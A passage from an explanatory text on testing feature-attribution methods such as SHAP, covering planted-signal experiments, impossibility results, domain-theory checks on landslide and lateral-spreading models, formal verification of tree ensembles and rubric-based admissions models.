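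SHAP values also depend on the background data. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (Barr, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation in which SHAP values seemed to shrink when two informative features were correlated. The correlation had changed the average prediction. When the researchers explained the same model with uncorrelated background data, the values looked much as they had without correlation.

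### Forcing a model to use the planted signal

A model may make little use of a planted watermark that matches the labels perfectly, because it can also learn from the rest of the image. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds, on the assumption that attributions would highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on those images could classify them accurately from the background alone, the animal alone or both together.

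They solved the problem by reassigning the labels first. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant the signal according to the new label. A model that ignores the signal has an expected accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\,1-r).$$

With $r=0.5$, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. The chance of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right by guessing is less than one in $10^{43}$, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the signal.

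Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species after reassigning the labels in this way. They altered the images in one class with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall in the area where the alteration can appear, even for images without it, because its absence also indicates the class.

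None of the five attribution methods consistently achieved this. SHAP did best, placing 69% of the attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would have placed 40% there. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. SHAP also gave smaller watermarks less attribution, although the networks relied on them just as much.

The group also labeled 12,000 beer reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A network classified these reviews with over 97% accuracy. Some researchers interpret attention weights as importance scores, but the articles received only 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

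Models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better, and nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, some of these models also selected articles from the other half.

### Signals the user does not suspect

Zhou and colleagues knew where to look for the signal, but a developer checking a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

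A network counted as relying on a signal if adding that signal to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class linked to the signal. It counted as normal if, for every signal, fewer than 10% switched.

For the hand X-rays, the ideal attribution map highlights only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to this map, attributions for networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Attributions for normal networks scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same kind of images. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks on images of cats and dogs.

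Testing on images without the tag simulates the situation of a developer who doesn't know about it. On these images, three of the four methods gave fairly different maps for the two kinds of network, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. This difference would help only a developer who also had a normal network to compare against, and the maps still wouldn't show a tag that isn't in the image. All four methods performed poorly with blur.

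The group then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about planted signals, the median rating for classifiers that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only those who used a method that tests for named concepts had a median below 3.

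More recent methods search the training data for the signal. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in some training images, then examined a test image that the network misclassified. An ordinary heatmap couldn't show the patch because the test image didn't contain it. The paper's method found training images that influenced the misclassification and highlighted the pixels in them that mattered, including the patch.

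*UNMASK* (2026) looks for cues that mislead text classifiers. It selects counterexamples, which are cases that contain a cue but don't have the label that usually accompanies it. If the model predicts that usual label more often for these cases than for cases without the cue, the method then tests altered versions of the text. This screening needs enough counterexamples and correct labels. If the records miss true positives, some apparent counterexamples are actually positive cases.

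### A physical system with known sensitivities

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a simplified model of convection in 1963 with three equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac83z.$$

The system circles two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and its switches between them are hard to predict. Its variables interact and feed back on one another, as in real weather, but one can calculate exactly how a small change in any of them affects the system's future. In the third equation, for instance, raising $y$ slightly makes $z$ grow faster if $x$ is positive and slower if $x$ is negative.

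Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a neural network to forecast the system 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance. They then compared seven attribution methods with three references computed from the equations alone:

| Reference from the equations | Matching methods |
|---|---|
| Slope at the current state | Saliency |
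| Slope multiplied by the current state | Gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Slope averaged along a path from a chosen baseline, multiplied by the distance from it | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a prediction among the inputs by passing it back through the network one layer at a time. The researchers tested three versions.

Each family agreed best with its own reference. For the two families in the lower rows, excluding one version of relevance propagation, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with their own family's reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's. The excluded version passes back only positive contributions at one layer, so it loses evidence that would lower the forecast. The signs of the scores separated these two families less clearly. They agreed with the matching reference 90%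 to 100% of the time and with the other 65% to 76% of the time.

Saliency is exactly the network's own slope, so any difference between saliency and the true slope is an error in what the network learned.

These differences were largest in the stable parts of the lobes, where the forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities. In the unstable region between the lobes, forecasts were worse but the sensitivities were closer to the truth. Higgs and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts don't show that a network has learned the right dynamics. However, forecast error correlated only weakly with instability (rank correlation 0.23).

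The scores depended heavily on the baseline. With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the two lobes about equal importance. With a state at the far left of the left lobe as the baseline, importance was almost zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe, because the scores were now relative to that extreme state.

SHAP and integrated gradients also evaluated the network on states that the real system never reaches, such as mixtures of the current state and the average one. Higgs and colleagues didn't measure how much these states distorted the scores. When they gave SHAP a background of real states close to the current one, its scores showed a pattern similar to saliency's, but this background changed what the scores measured as well as making the inputs more realistic. Higgs and colleagues recommend using realistic baselines and grouping correlated variables.

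### Why a score can miss a spurious feature

Tests with planted signals show that attribution methods sometimes fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of these methods can't be reliable for every model. The theorem is about how a small change in one feature affects a prediction, for example whether darkening a watermark would change a diagnosis.

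Suppose the watermark's darkness runs from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 0.5 in the image. The table gives four models' predictions, which change linearly between the points.

| Model | At 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | Score at 0.5 | Effect of darkening slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | Raises the prediction |
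| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | Lowers the prediction |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |

If nothing else affects the prediction, the score must equal the prediction at 0.5 minus the prediction at 0. Models A, B and C therefore get the same score although they respond differently to darkening. Model D doesn't respond to darkening but gets a high score.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete, or efficient, if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function and background values. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

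Suppose a user applies any rule to the scores to decide whether a model responds to the watermark. Let the sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of detecting a response, over all models with one particular response. Let the specificity be its lowest chance of correctly finding none, over all models without one. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on these scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same is true for deciding whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the prediction.

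The theorem requires that the feature can vary around its current value, with some background values outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Common neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and SHAP does recover the behaviour of linear models.

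The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a method could still work well for the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The tests covered changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, so they don't show that SHAP fails at dividing the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.

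To test how a model responds to a feature near a given input, one can change the feature many times and rerun the model each time. Bilodeau and colleagues define a response as a change of over 1% in the output when the features change by 5%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response to a set of ten features more than 90% of the time, without false alarms, if the output can't change faster than the inputs.

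### A stress test for one's own data

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before analysing a real model: train models that must use known features, then check that the planned attribution method highlights them. Analysts can test for missing labels in a similar way, by deleting labels from good records as Steger and colleagues did with landslides:

1. Choose the best-recorded area, train several models with different seeds, and note each feature's average score, sign and rank.
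2. Write down which labels are probably missing elsewhere, and a plausible range for how many.
3. Delete labels in that pattern at several rates, and retrain with the same settings and background data.
4. Delete the same number of labels at random and retrain again, to see how much a loss of positives alone changes the scores.
5. Record the deletion rate at which each sign or rank changes by more than it does between seeds.

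The deletions should match the real data. If unrecorded landslides count as negatives elsewhere, the analyst should relabel the deleted positives as negatives instead of removing those places from the data.

Suppose that a well-surveyed district has three independent features (steep slope, clay soil and a nearby road), each present at half the places. The probability of a landslide is

$$0.1+0.4\cdot\text{slope}+0.1\cdot\text{clay}-0.04\cdot\text{road}.$$

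The analyst suspects that people elsewhere miss landslides away from roads. If the models fit the records perfectly, the average absolute SHAP values are:

| Landslides kept away from roads | Slope | Clay | Road | Effect of a road on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.020 | Lowers it |
| 80% | 0.180 | 0.045 | 0.015 | Raises it |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.038 | 0.068 | Raises it |
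| 25% | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.111 | Raises it |

The sign of the road's effect reverses once more than 11% of the landslides away from roads are missing. The road's score exceeds clay's once 35% are missing and slope's once 80% are missing. In the second row, the road's score is smaller than with complete records, so an analyst who looked only at a bar chart of the scores would miss the reversal.

If between 20% and 50% of landslides are probably missing, this kind of error would not move slope from first place, but it could change whether roads raise or lower the prediction, and it could change the order of clay and road. Deleting as many landslides as in the 50% row, but at random, would give scores of 0.147, 0.037 and 0.015, and roads would still lower the prediction. The change in the road's score therefore comes from the pattern of the deletions.

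A model of the whole region might have scores like those in the 50% row. Such scores would be consistent with missing records but wouldn't prove that any are missing, since roads could really make landslides more likely outside the surveyed district.

The test shows only how the scores respond to the patterns of missing records it includes. Suppose people record every landslide on flat ground but only a quarter of those on steep ground, perhaps because farmers quickly repair steep fields. The scores would then be 0.009 for slope, 0.031 for clay and 0.013 for the road, so slope would fall from first place to last. Deleting landslides away from roads would not reveal this problem, and no deletion test covers places that people wrongly recorded as landslides.

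The best-recorded area may also have gaps of its own, in which case the test measures only the effect of additional gaps. The area may also differ from the rest of the region. For example, if all of it lies close to roads, it has no landslides far from roads to delete.

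## Checking scores against domain theory

A domain-theory check compares the effects a model has learned with what analysts already know about the subject. A geologist, for example, knows that flat ground rarely slides and can check whether a landslide model has learned this. Analysts can use the check even when they can't build known effects into the data. It can reveal errors that don't show up in tests on held-out records, because the analysts' knowledge doesn't come from those records.

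### Writing down expectations before seeing the scores

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* notes that some researchers want domain experts to confirm SHAP results. This is a stricter test if the experts commit themselves in advance. For each feature, they can write down:

1. the sign of its effect, meaning whether higher values raise or lower the risk
2. the shape, for example a steady rise, a levelling off or a jump at some threshold
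3. the rough size, compared with other features
4. whether the effect should be the same in every region
5. whether the feature should have no effect at all.

They also need to list separately the effects that uneven recording would produce. For the landslide map, this list would include more recorded landslides near roads.

If experts predict the signs of five effects and the model's signs are random, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five match. Experts who see the signs first can make their explanation fit any result.

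A bar chart of average absolute scores is no use for this comparison because it shows neither signs nor shapes. Plots of SHAP values against feature values show both, but people can misread them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who draws intuitive conclusions from such a plot for age, relying on assumptions that may not hold for complex models.

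Earthquake engineering provides an example. When an earthquake hit Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011, wet soil in many places turned liquid and slid sideways, which engineers call lateral spreading. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, modelled it with data on 7,291 sites, of which 3,055 had spread. Their model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair of features, which lets engineers compare the learned effects directly with soil mechanics. The table shows the curves for single features.

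| Feature | Expected effect on the risk | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of groundwater | Deeper water lowers it | Mostly as expected, but water less than 0.7 m deep also lowers it |
| Peak shaking | Stronger shaking raises it | Raises it between 0.42 and 0.51 g, strongly lowers it above 0.51 g |
| Distance to the river | Greater distance lowers it | As expected, with a sudden drop just beyond 0.1 km |
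| Slope | Steeper ground raises it | Small and without a clear trend |
| Elevation | No clear expectation | Raises it below 1.3 m, irregular above |

The shaking result is the most surprising. Similar patterns appeared in the SHAP values of a random forest and an XGBoost model, but all three models were trained on data from the same sites.

### What could explain a mismatch

Before looking for a cause, the analyst should change the feature and rerun the model to check whether it responds as the score suggests. If it does, there are at least four possible explanations.

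| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Uneven labels | The mismatch disappears after someone rechecks the labels of a random sample |
| Correlated or missing features | It disappears when the analyst adds the missing feature or scores the correlated features as a group |
| Too little data | Few cases lie in the range concerned, and the effect changes when the model trains on resampled data |
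| Wrong theory | It persists in new, carefully recorded data that include the other relevant features |

Restricting the data to a well-surveyed area takes less work than rechecking labels, but it separates the causes less clearly because the area may also have different soil or too few cases.

Only 21 of the Christchurch training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 m deep, and only 2 of these had spread. Hsiao and colleagues attribute the odd result to this imbalance, which they think reflects a relevant feature missing from the model, such as soil type. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because if 21 independent sites spread at the dataset's average rate of 42%, two or fewer would spread only 0.14% of the time. But neighbouring sites share soil and shaking, so the 21 may amount to only a few independent observations. Adding soil type to the model would test the researchers' explanation.

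A missing feature can produce a mismatch even if the theory, the labels and the model are all correct. Suppose that clay never spreads, and that sand spreads with a probability of 0.4 in weak shaking and 0.6 in strong shaking. If 20% of the weakly shaken sites and 80% of the strongly shaken ones are clay, the overall rates are

$$0.8\times0.4=0.32\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.2\times0.6=0.12.$$

A model without soil type correctly predicts less spreading at the strongly shaken sites. This is consistent with soil mechanics, in which stronger shaking increases spreading in the same soil, because the sites have different soils.

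An independent calculation can sometimes show whether a label is wrong. In *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*, Mahshook and Banerjee (2026) trained a random forest to predict spin Hall conductivity, which measures how well a material converts an electric current into a flow of electron spin. For hafnium carbide, the model predicted 695 in the field's usual units, but the label in the training data was 3.62. They then calculated the value from quantum physics and got 120, so the prediction was about six times the calculated value and the label was about one thirty-third of it.

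Such calculations also have errors. For another compound, W₃Ta, two published calculations give 1,011 and 2,250. This difference is large, but much smaller than the discrepancy in the hafnium carbide label.

Mahshook and Banerjee also examined a feature meant to describe a compound's outer electrons. SHAP showed that the feature raised predictions much more for compounds containing platinum, which dominate the high values in the training data. The researchers therefore expected the model to underestimate good compounds without platinum. For one of these, HgOsPb₂, the model predicted 717 and the physics calculation gave 2,703. This fits their explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because the model predicted no value above 2,000 for any of about 40,000 compounds and so would probably underestimate any extreme value.

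In a test on held-out compounds, raising the predictions by 20% for platinum-free compounds with heavy elements had only a small effect. It put 19 of the 25 best compounds in the top 150, instead of 17. With other definitions of a good compound, the change made no difference or made the results worse.

### Three models of South Tyrol

The expectations also have to match what the labels record. In South Tyrol, a mountainous province of northern Italy, the landslide inventory contains events that led the road service or the geological office to intervene. Steger, Mair and colleagues built three models from these records in *Correlation does not imply geomorphic causation in data-driven landslide susceptibility modelling* (2021). Some were highly accurate, but none produced a plausible map of where the ground is prone to slide.

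Slides from an earlier presentation of the work, *The necessity to consider the landslide data origin* (2020), give preliminary results for 1,928 landslides:

| Model | Treatment of features that may affect recording | AUC | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Used like any other feature | 0.87 | Highest risk near roads and paths, on moderate slopes |
| Bias-corrected | Used in training, averaged out in prediction | 0.59 | Much the same risk on all hillsides |
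| Intervention index | Mostly kept, to predict landslides that need intervention | 0.88 | Places where damage is likely |

In the usual model, the effect of slope is consistent with domain theory. The model predicts few landslides on flat or very steep ground, which the researchers consider a real effect. Distance to roads and paths is also among the most influential features, but its importance probably reflects which landslides the authorities dealt with.

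The bias-corrected model resembles the mixed-effects models that worked well in Lower Austria. It failed here partly because the records leave out most landslides far from roads. Features such as altitude also affect both landslides and recording, so averaging them out also removes their real effects on landslides. The nearly uniform map is better evidence of the failure than the low AUC, because the test records are incomplete too.

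The intervention index instead predicts where a landslide will require action. A strong effect of roads can be an error in a map of unstable ground, but it is plausible here because a landslide near a road is more likely to do damage. The model also correctly identified most of the places where landslides caused damage in a storm in November 2019.

Stabilising a slope can also change its risk. In their presentation abstract, Steger and colleagues report that slopes engineers had stabilised after earlier landslides didn't slide again in recent storms. A model trained on those earlier landslides could still rate the slopes as dangerous, so the researchers recommend showing past landslides on the same map as the model's ratings.

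### Checking a rule for every possible input

A local SHAP value describes one prediction, but a physical rule usually covers a whole range of cases. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, tested four such rules on models of the Christchurch data:

- **Groundwater:** the model never predicts spreading where groundwater is more than 5 m deep.
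- **Shaking:** stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** the model never predicts spreading more than 2.5 km from the river with shaking below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** the distance rule holds at least where the slope is below 0.1%.

If $f(x)$ is the predicted log-odds, the groundwater rule is

$$\text{groundwater depth}>5\text{ m}\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)\le0\qquad\text{for every possible }x.$$

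A decision tree is a set of if-then statements, so one can write an ensemble of trees as a logical formula. Kumar gave this formula to a program called a solver, which searches for an input that breaks the rule. The solver either finds one or proves none exists.

For the shaking rule, Kumar could check the 100 trees of an XGBoost model one at a time, because if no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. This took less than a second, compared with eight minutes for checking the whole ensemble at once. Checking trees separately can prove that a model satisfies the rule but not that it violates the rule, because other trees may offset a tree whose output falls.

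XGBoost broke the groundwater rule on one input by predicting a 91% probability of spreading where the water was 5.65 m deep. The SHAP values, in log-odds, were +1.67 for distance to the river, +0.61 for shaking, +0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater, so the feature whose rule the model had broken ranked last.

SHAP correctly described how the model reached this prediction. Groundwater's score had the right sign, since deep water should lower the risk, but it was too small in magnitude. The predicted log-odds were 2.31, so with the other contributions unchanged, groundwater would have needed a score of −2.43 or lower to satisfy the rule. An engineer who had written down only the expected sign would have missed the error.

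Checking many points doesn't prove a rule either. Kumar tested whether XGBoost followed the distance rule on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the river that was narrower than the grid spacing.

A violation this small may not matter in practice. The predicted probability was 54%, just over the threshold for predicting spreading, and a builder would hardly care about a strip 5 m wide. The 91% prediction is a much more serious error. The solver returns only yes or no, so an engineer still has to judge how large a violation is and whether any real site resembles it. A proof also covers only the rules someone has written down, and a model that obeys them can still make wrong predictions.

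### What enforcing the rules costs

Kumar then trained models with monotonic constraints, which prevent the prediction from falling, or from rising, as a feature increases. The table shows the five models that Kumar checked with formal methods.

| Model | Accuracy | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | None |
| XGBoost, constraints on groundwater, distance and shaking | 69.3% | Shaking |
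| Explainable boosting machine | 80.1% | None |
| Explainable boosting machine, constraint on shaking | 70.5% | Shaking |
| Explainable boosting machine, constraints on all four features | 67.2% | Shaking, distance, flat ground |

A constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, so deep groundwater can lower the risk and still leave it above 50% if the site is close to the river. Even the last model narrowly breaks the groundwater rule, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m.

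Kumar trained 33 variants and tested whether each was consistent with the shaking rule on 120 sampled combinations of the other features. The 17 constrained variants always passed, with accuracies between 67.2% and 70.5%. The 16 unconstrained variants failed nearly every time, with accuracies between 74.0% and 84.2%. No variant was both consistent with the shaking rule and more than 80% accurate.

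Always predicting no spreading would be right for 58% of the sites. The constraints on XGBoost therefore removed more than half of its advantage over this baseline, and the full set of constraints on the explainable boosting machine did the same to that model. A loss this large suggests that the data contain a strong pattern that the rules don't explain. Soil type is one possible source of the pattern, as in the clay example.

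Hsiao and colleagues corrected their model by hand instead. They replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance, and parts of the surfaces for pairs of these features, with versions that fit soil mechanics. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 80% to 75%, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong.

The edits also changed the importance scores. The score for shaking rose from 0.53 to 0.75, and the score for the combination of distance and shaking rose from 0.52 to 0.81, making it the highest. These scores describe the edited model correctly, but they are no longer independent evidence for the theory, because the researchers used the theory to draw the curves.

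At one site near the river, strong shaking caused no spreading. The original model predicted this correctly, though its score for the combination of distance and shaking was −3.7, which contradicts soil mechanics. The edited model gave the combination +3.2 and wrongly predicted spreading. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the edited model's logic is still better, and that a missing feature such as soil type probably explains why the site was stable. But the edit doesn't add that feature, and an engineer who looks only at the edited model would no longer see any sign that one is missing.

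Constraints can hide bad labels in the same way. Suppose landslides occur at 50% of steep places and 10% of flat ones. If people record every landslide on flat ground but only a tenth of those on steep ground, the recorded rates are 5% for steep ground and 10% for flat. A model trained on these records would predict that steep ground is safer, which should alert a geologist to a problem.

Now suppose the analyst adds a constraint that a steep slope can't lower the prediction. The best the model can do is predict the average, 7.5%, everywhere. Slope's score rises from negative to zero, which removes the clearest sign of the recording problem, but the model still predicts 7.5% at steep places where the true risk is 50%. Analysts should therefore keep the unconstrained model and find out why it violated the constraint before they use the constrained one.

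### When the error looks more plausible than the truth

The most serious weakness of a domain-theory check is that a recording error can produce a result that agrees with the theory. In the Lower Austrian experiment, deleting records from drier municipalities changed the odds ratio for precipitation from an implausible 0.92 to a plausible 1.86. Anyone checking the sign of the effect would have rejected the original result and accepted the one the deletions created.

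The check would have failed on the synthetic map too, where the researchers had given precipitation no effect.

Agreement with theory supports an effect only if agreement would be less likely without the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{artefact}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artefact})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{artefact})}.$$

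Here "artefact" means that uneven recording produced the effect. If the sign would be positive under both explanations, the last fraction is about 1 and the match provides almost no evidence. Analysts therefore need the second list, of effects that uneven recording would produce. Someone who knew that the dry municipalities kept poor records would have put a positive sign for precipitation on both lists, and would have known that the sign couldn't show which explanation was right.

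Checking the other expectations might have revealed the error. Annual precipitation in the area ranges from about 900 to 1,100 mm. An odds ratio of 1.86 for every 50 mm means the odds of a landslide are $1.86^4\approx12$ times as high in the wettest part as in the driest. That is a large effect for a difference of 200 mm a year, especially since single storms and melting snow trigger most of these landslides.

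A better test would have been to check whether the effect is constant across regions. The deletions were random within the affected municipalities, so if the effect was originally the same in municipalities with good and poor records, a separate model for each group should have roughly recovered it. The strong positive effect appears only when one model covers both groups.

### Explanations after the fact

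Experts can usually think of a reason for whatever ranking they see. If distance to roads ranks first in importance for a landslide map, a geologist can point out that road cuts weaken slopes. If it ranks last, the geologist can say that engineers reinforce the slopes beside roads. Both explanations are reasonable, so neither ranking would lead the geologist to doubt the labels.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns of hindsight bias, in which people who have seen an explanation wrongly believe they could have predicted the model's output. Explanations can also persuade people without being informative. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes earlier research on "placebic" explanations, which seem informative but contain no useful information.

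A feeling of understanding is also a poor guide. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations similar to feature importance scores to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' self-ratings were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If this also holds for experts, their confidence is least informative when the scores are wrong.

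The studies in this section show how easily researchers can adjust their expectations to match their results. Hsiao and colleagues tried to fit a smooth curve to the effect of distance from the river. When it didn't fit, they reasoned that a riverbank acts more like a threshold and used a step instead. They may well be right, but they chose the step after seeing the data, so the same data can't confirm it.

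Mahshook and Banerjee calculated two values for each compound and said they would compare the model's prediction with the peak value, which matches the definition of the training labels. For BiPt, the model predicted 814 and the peak value was 1,229. They instead reported that the prediction was within 8% of the other value, 883, which they consider more physically relevant.

Writing down expectations with a date makes such changes visible. Researchers can also hide the real ranking among 19 shuffled ones and ask experts to pick it out. An expert who guesses will be right 5% of the time. If the experts do no better, their approval of the real ranking is weak evidence that it is correct. If they do better, the ranking fits their knowledge, but it could still be wrong in the way the precipitation result was.

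### Choosing the inputs on theoretical grounds

Theory can also guide the choice of features before training. In *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) trained a neural network to predict how weather systems over the Gulf Stream region carry heat, moisture and momentum up and down. They left out sea surface temperature and the share of each grid cell covered by land, because the network could have used these to identify a location instead of learning how the atmosphere behaves there. But the sea surface does heat the air above it, so some of the importance of its temperature will pass to features such as air temperature.

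Isley and colleagues tested this approach on labels with a known bias. They raised men's scores and lowered women's in their admissions data, and models based on text embeddings learned the bias. With admissions staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 criteria, such as coursework, grades and work experience. Language models scored each application on these criteria, and the researchers trained new models on these scores.

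The rubric scores contained much less information about gender than the embeddings did. A model could predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996, but from the rubric scores with an AUC of only 0.617. Removing names, pronouns and similar cues before computing the embeddings lowered their AUC only to 0.813. The rubric models gave almost the same predictions for the male and female versions of an application, however large the bias in the labels.

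The embedding models predicted the biased scores better than the rubric models did, but were worse at predicting the original ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem explains why. If admissions officers judge applicants only by what the rubric covers, the embeddings add no information about the original score once the rubric scores are known. Adding them to the model can then improve predictions of the biased score only by worsening predictions of the original one. As with the landslide maps, choosing the model by its accuracy on the available labels would have led to the wrong choice.

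This test somewhat favours the rubric because Isley and colleagues treated the admissions officers' original scores as the truth, and staff from the same programme helped write the rubric. If the staff share a mistaken idea of what makes a good student, both the rubric and the scores will reflect it.

A rubric also can't remove a bias in one of its criteria. In another simulation, the researchers raised the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still treated the male and female versions of an application alike, but they selected weaker students as the bonus grew. The applicant's main subject was one of the criteria, so the models could learn the bonus directly. Importance scores would probably overstate how much the subject matters, and admissions officers would have little reason to question the high score, since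 they had helped to make the subject a criterion.
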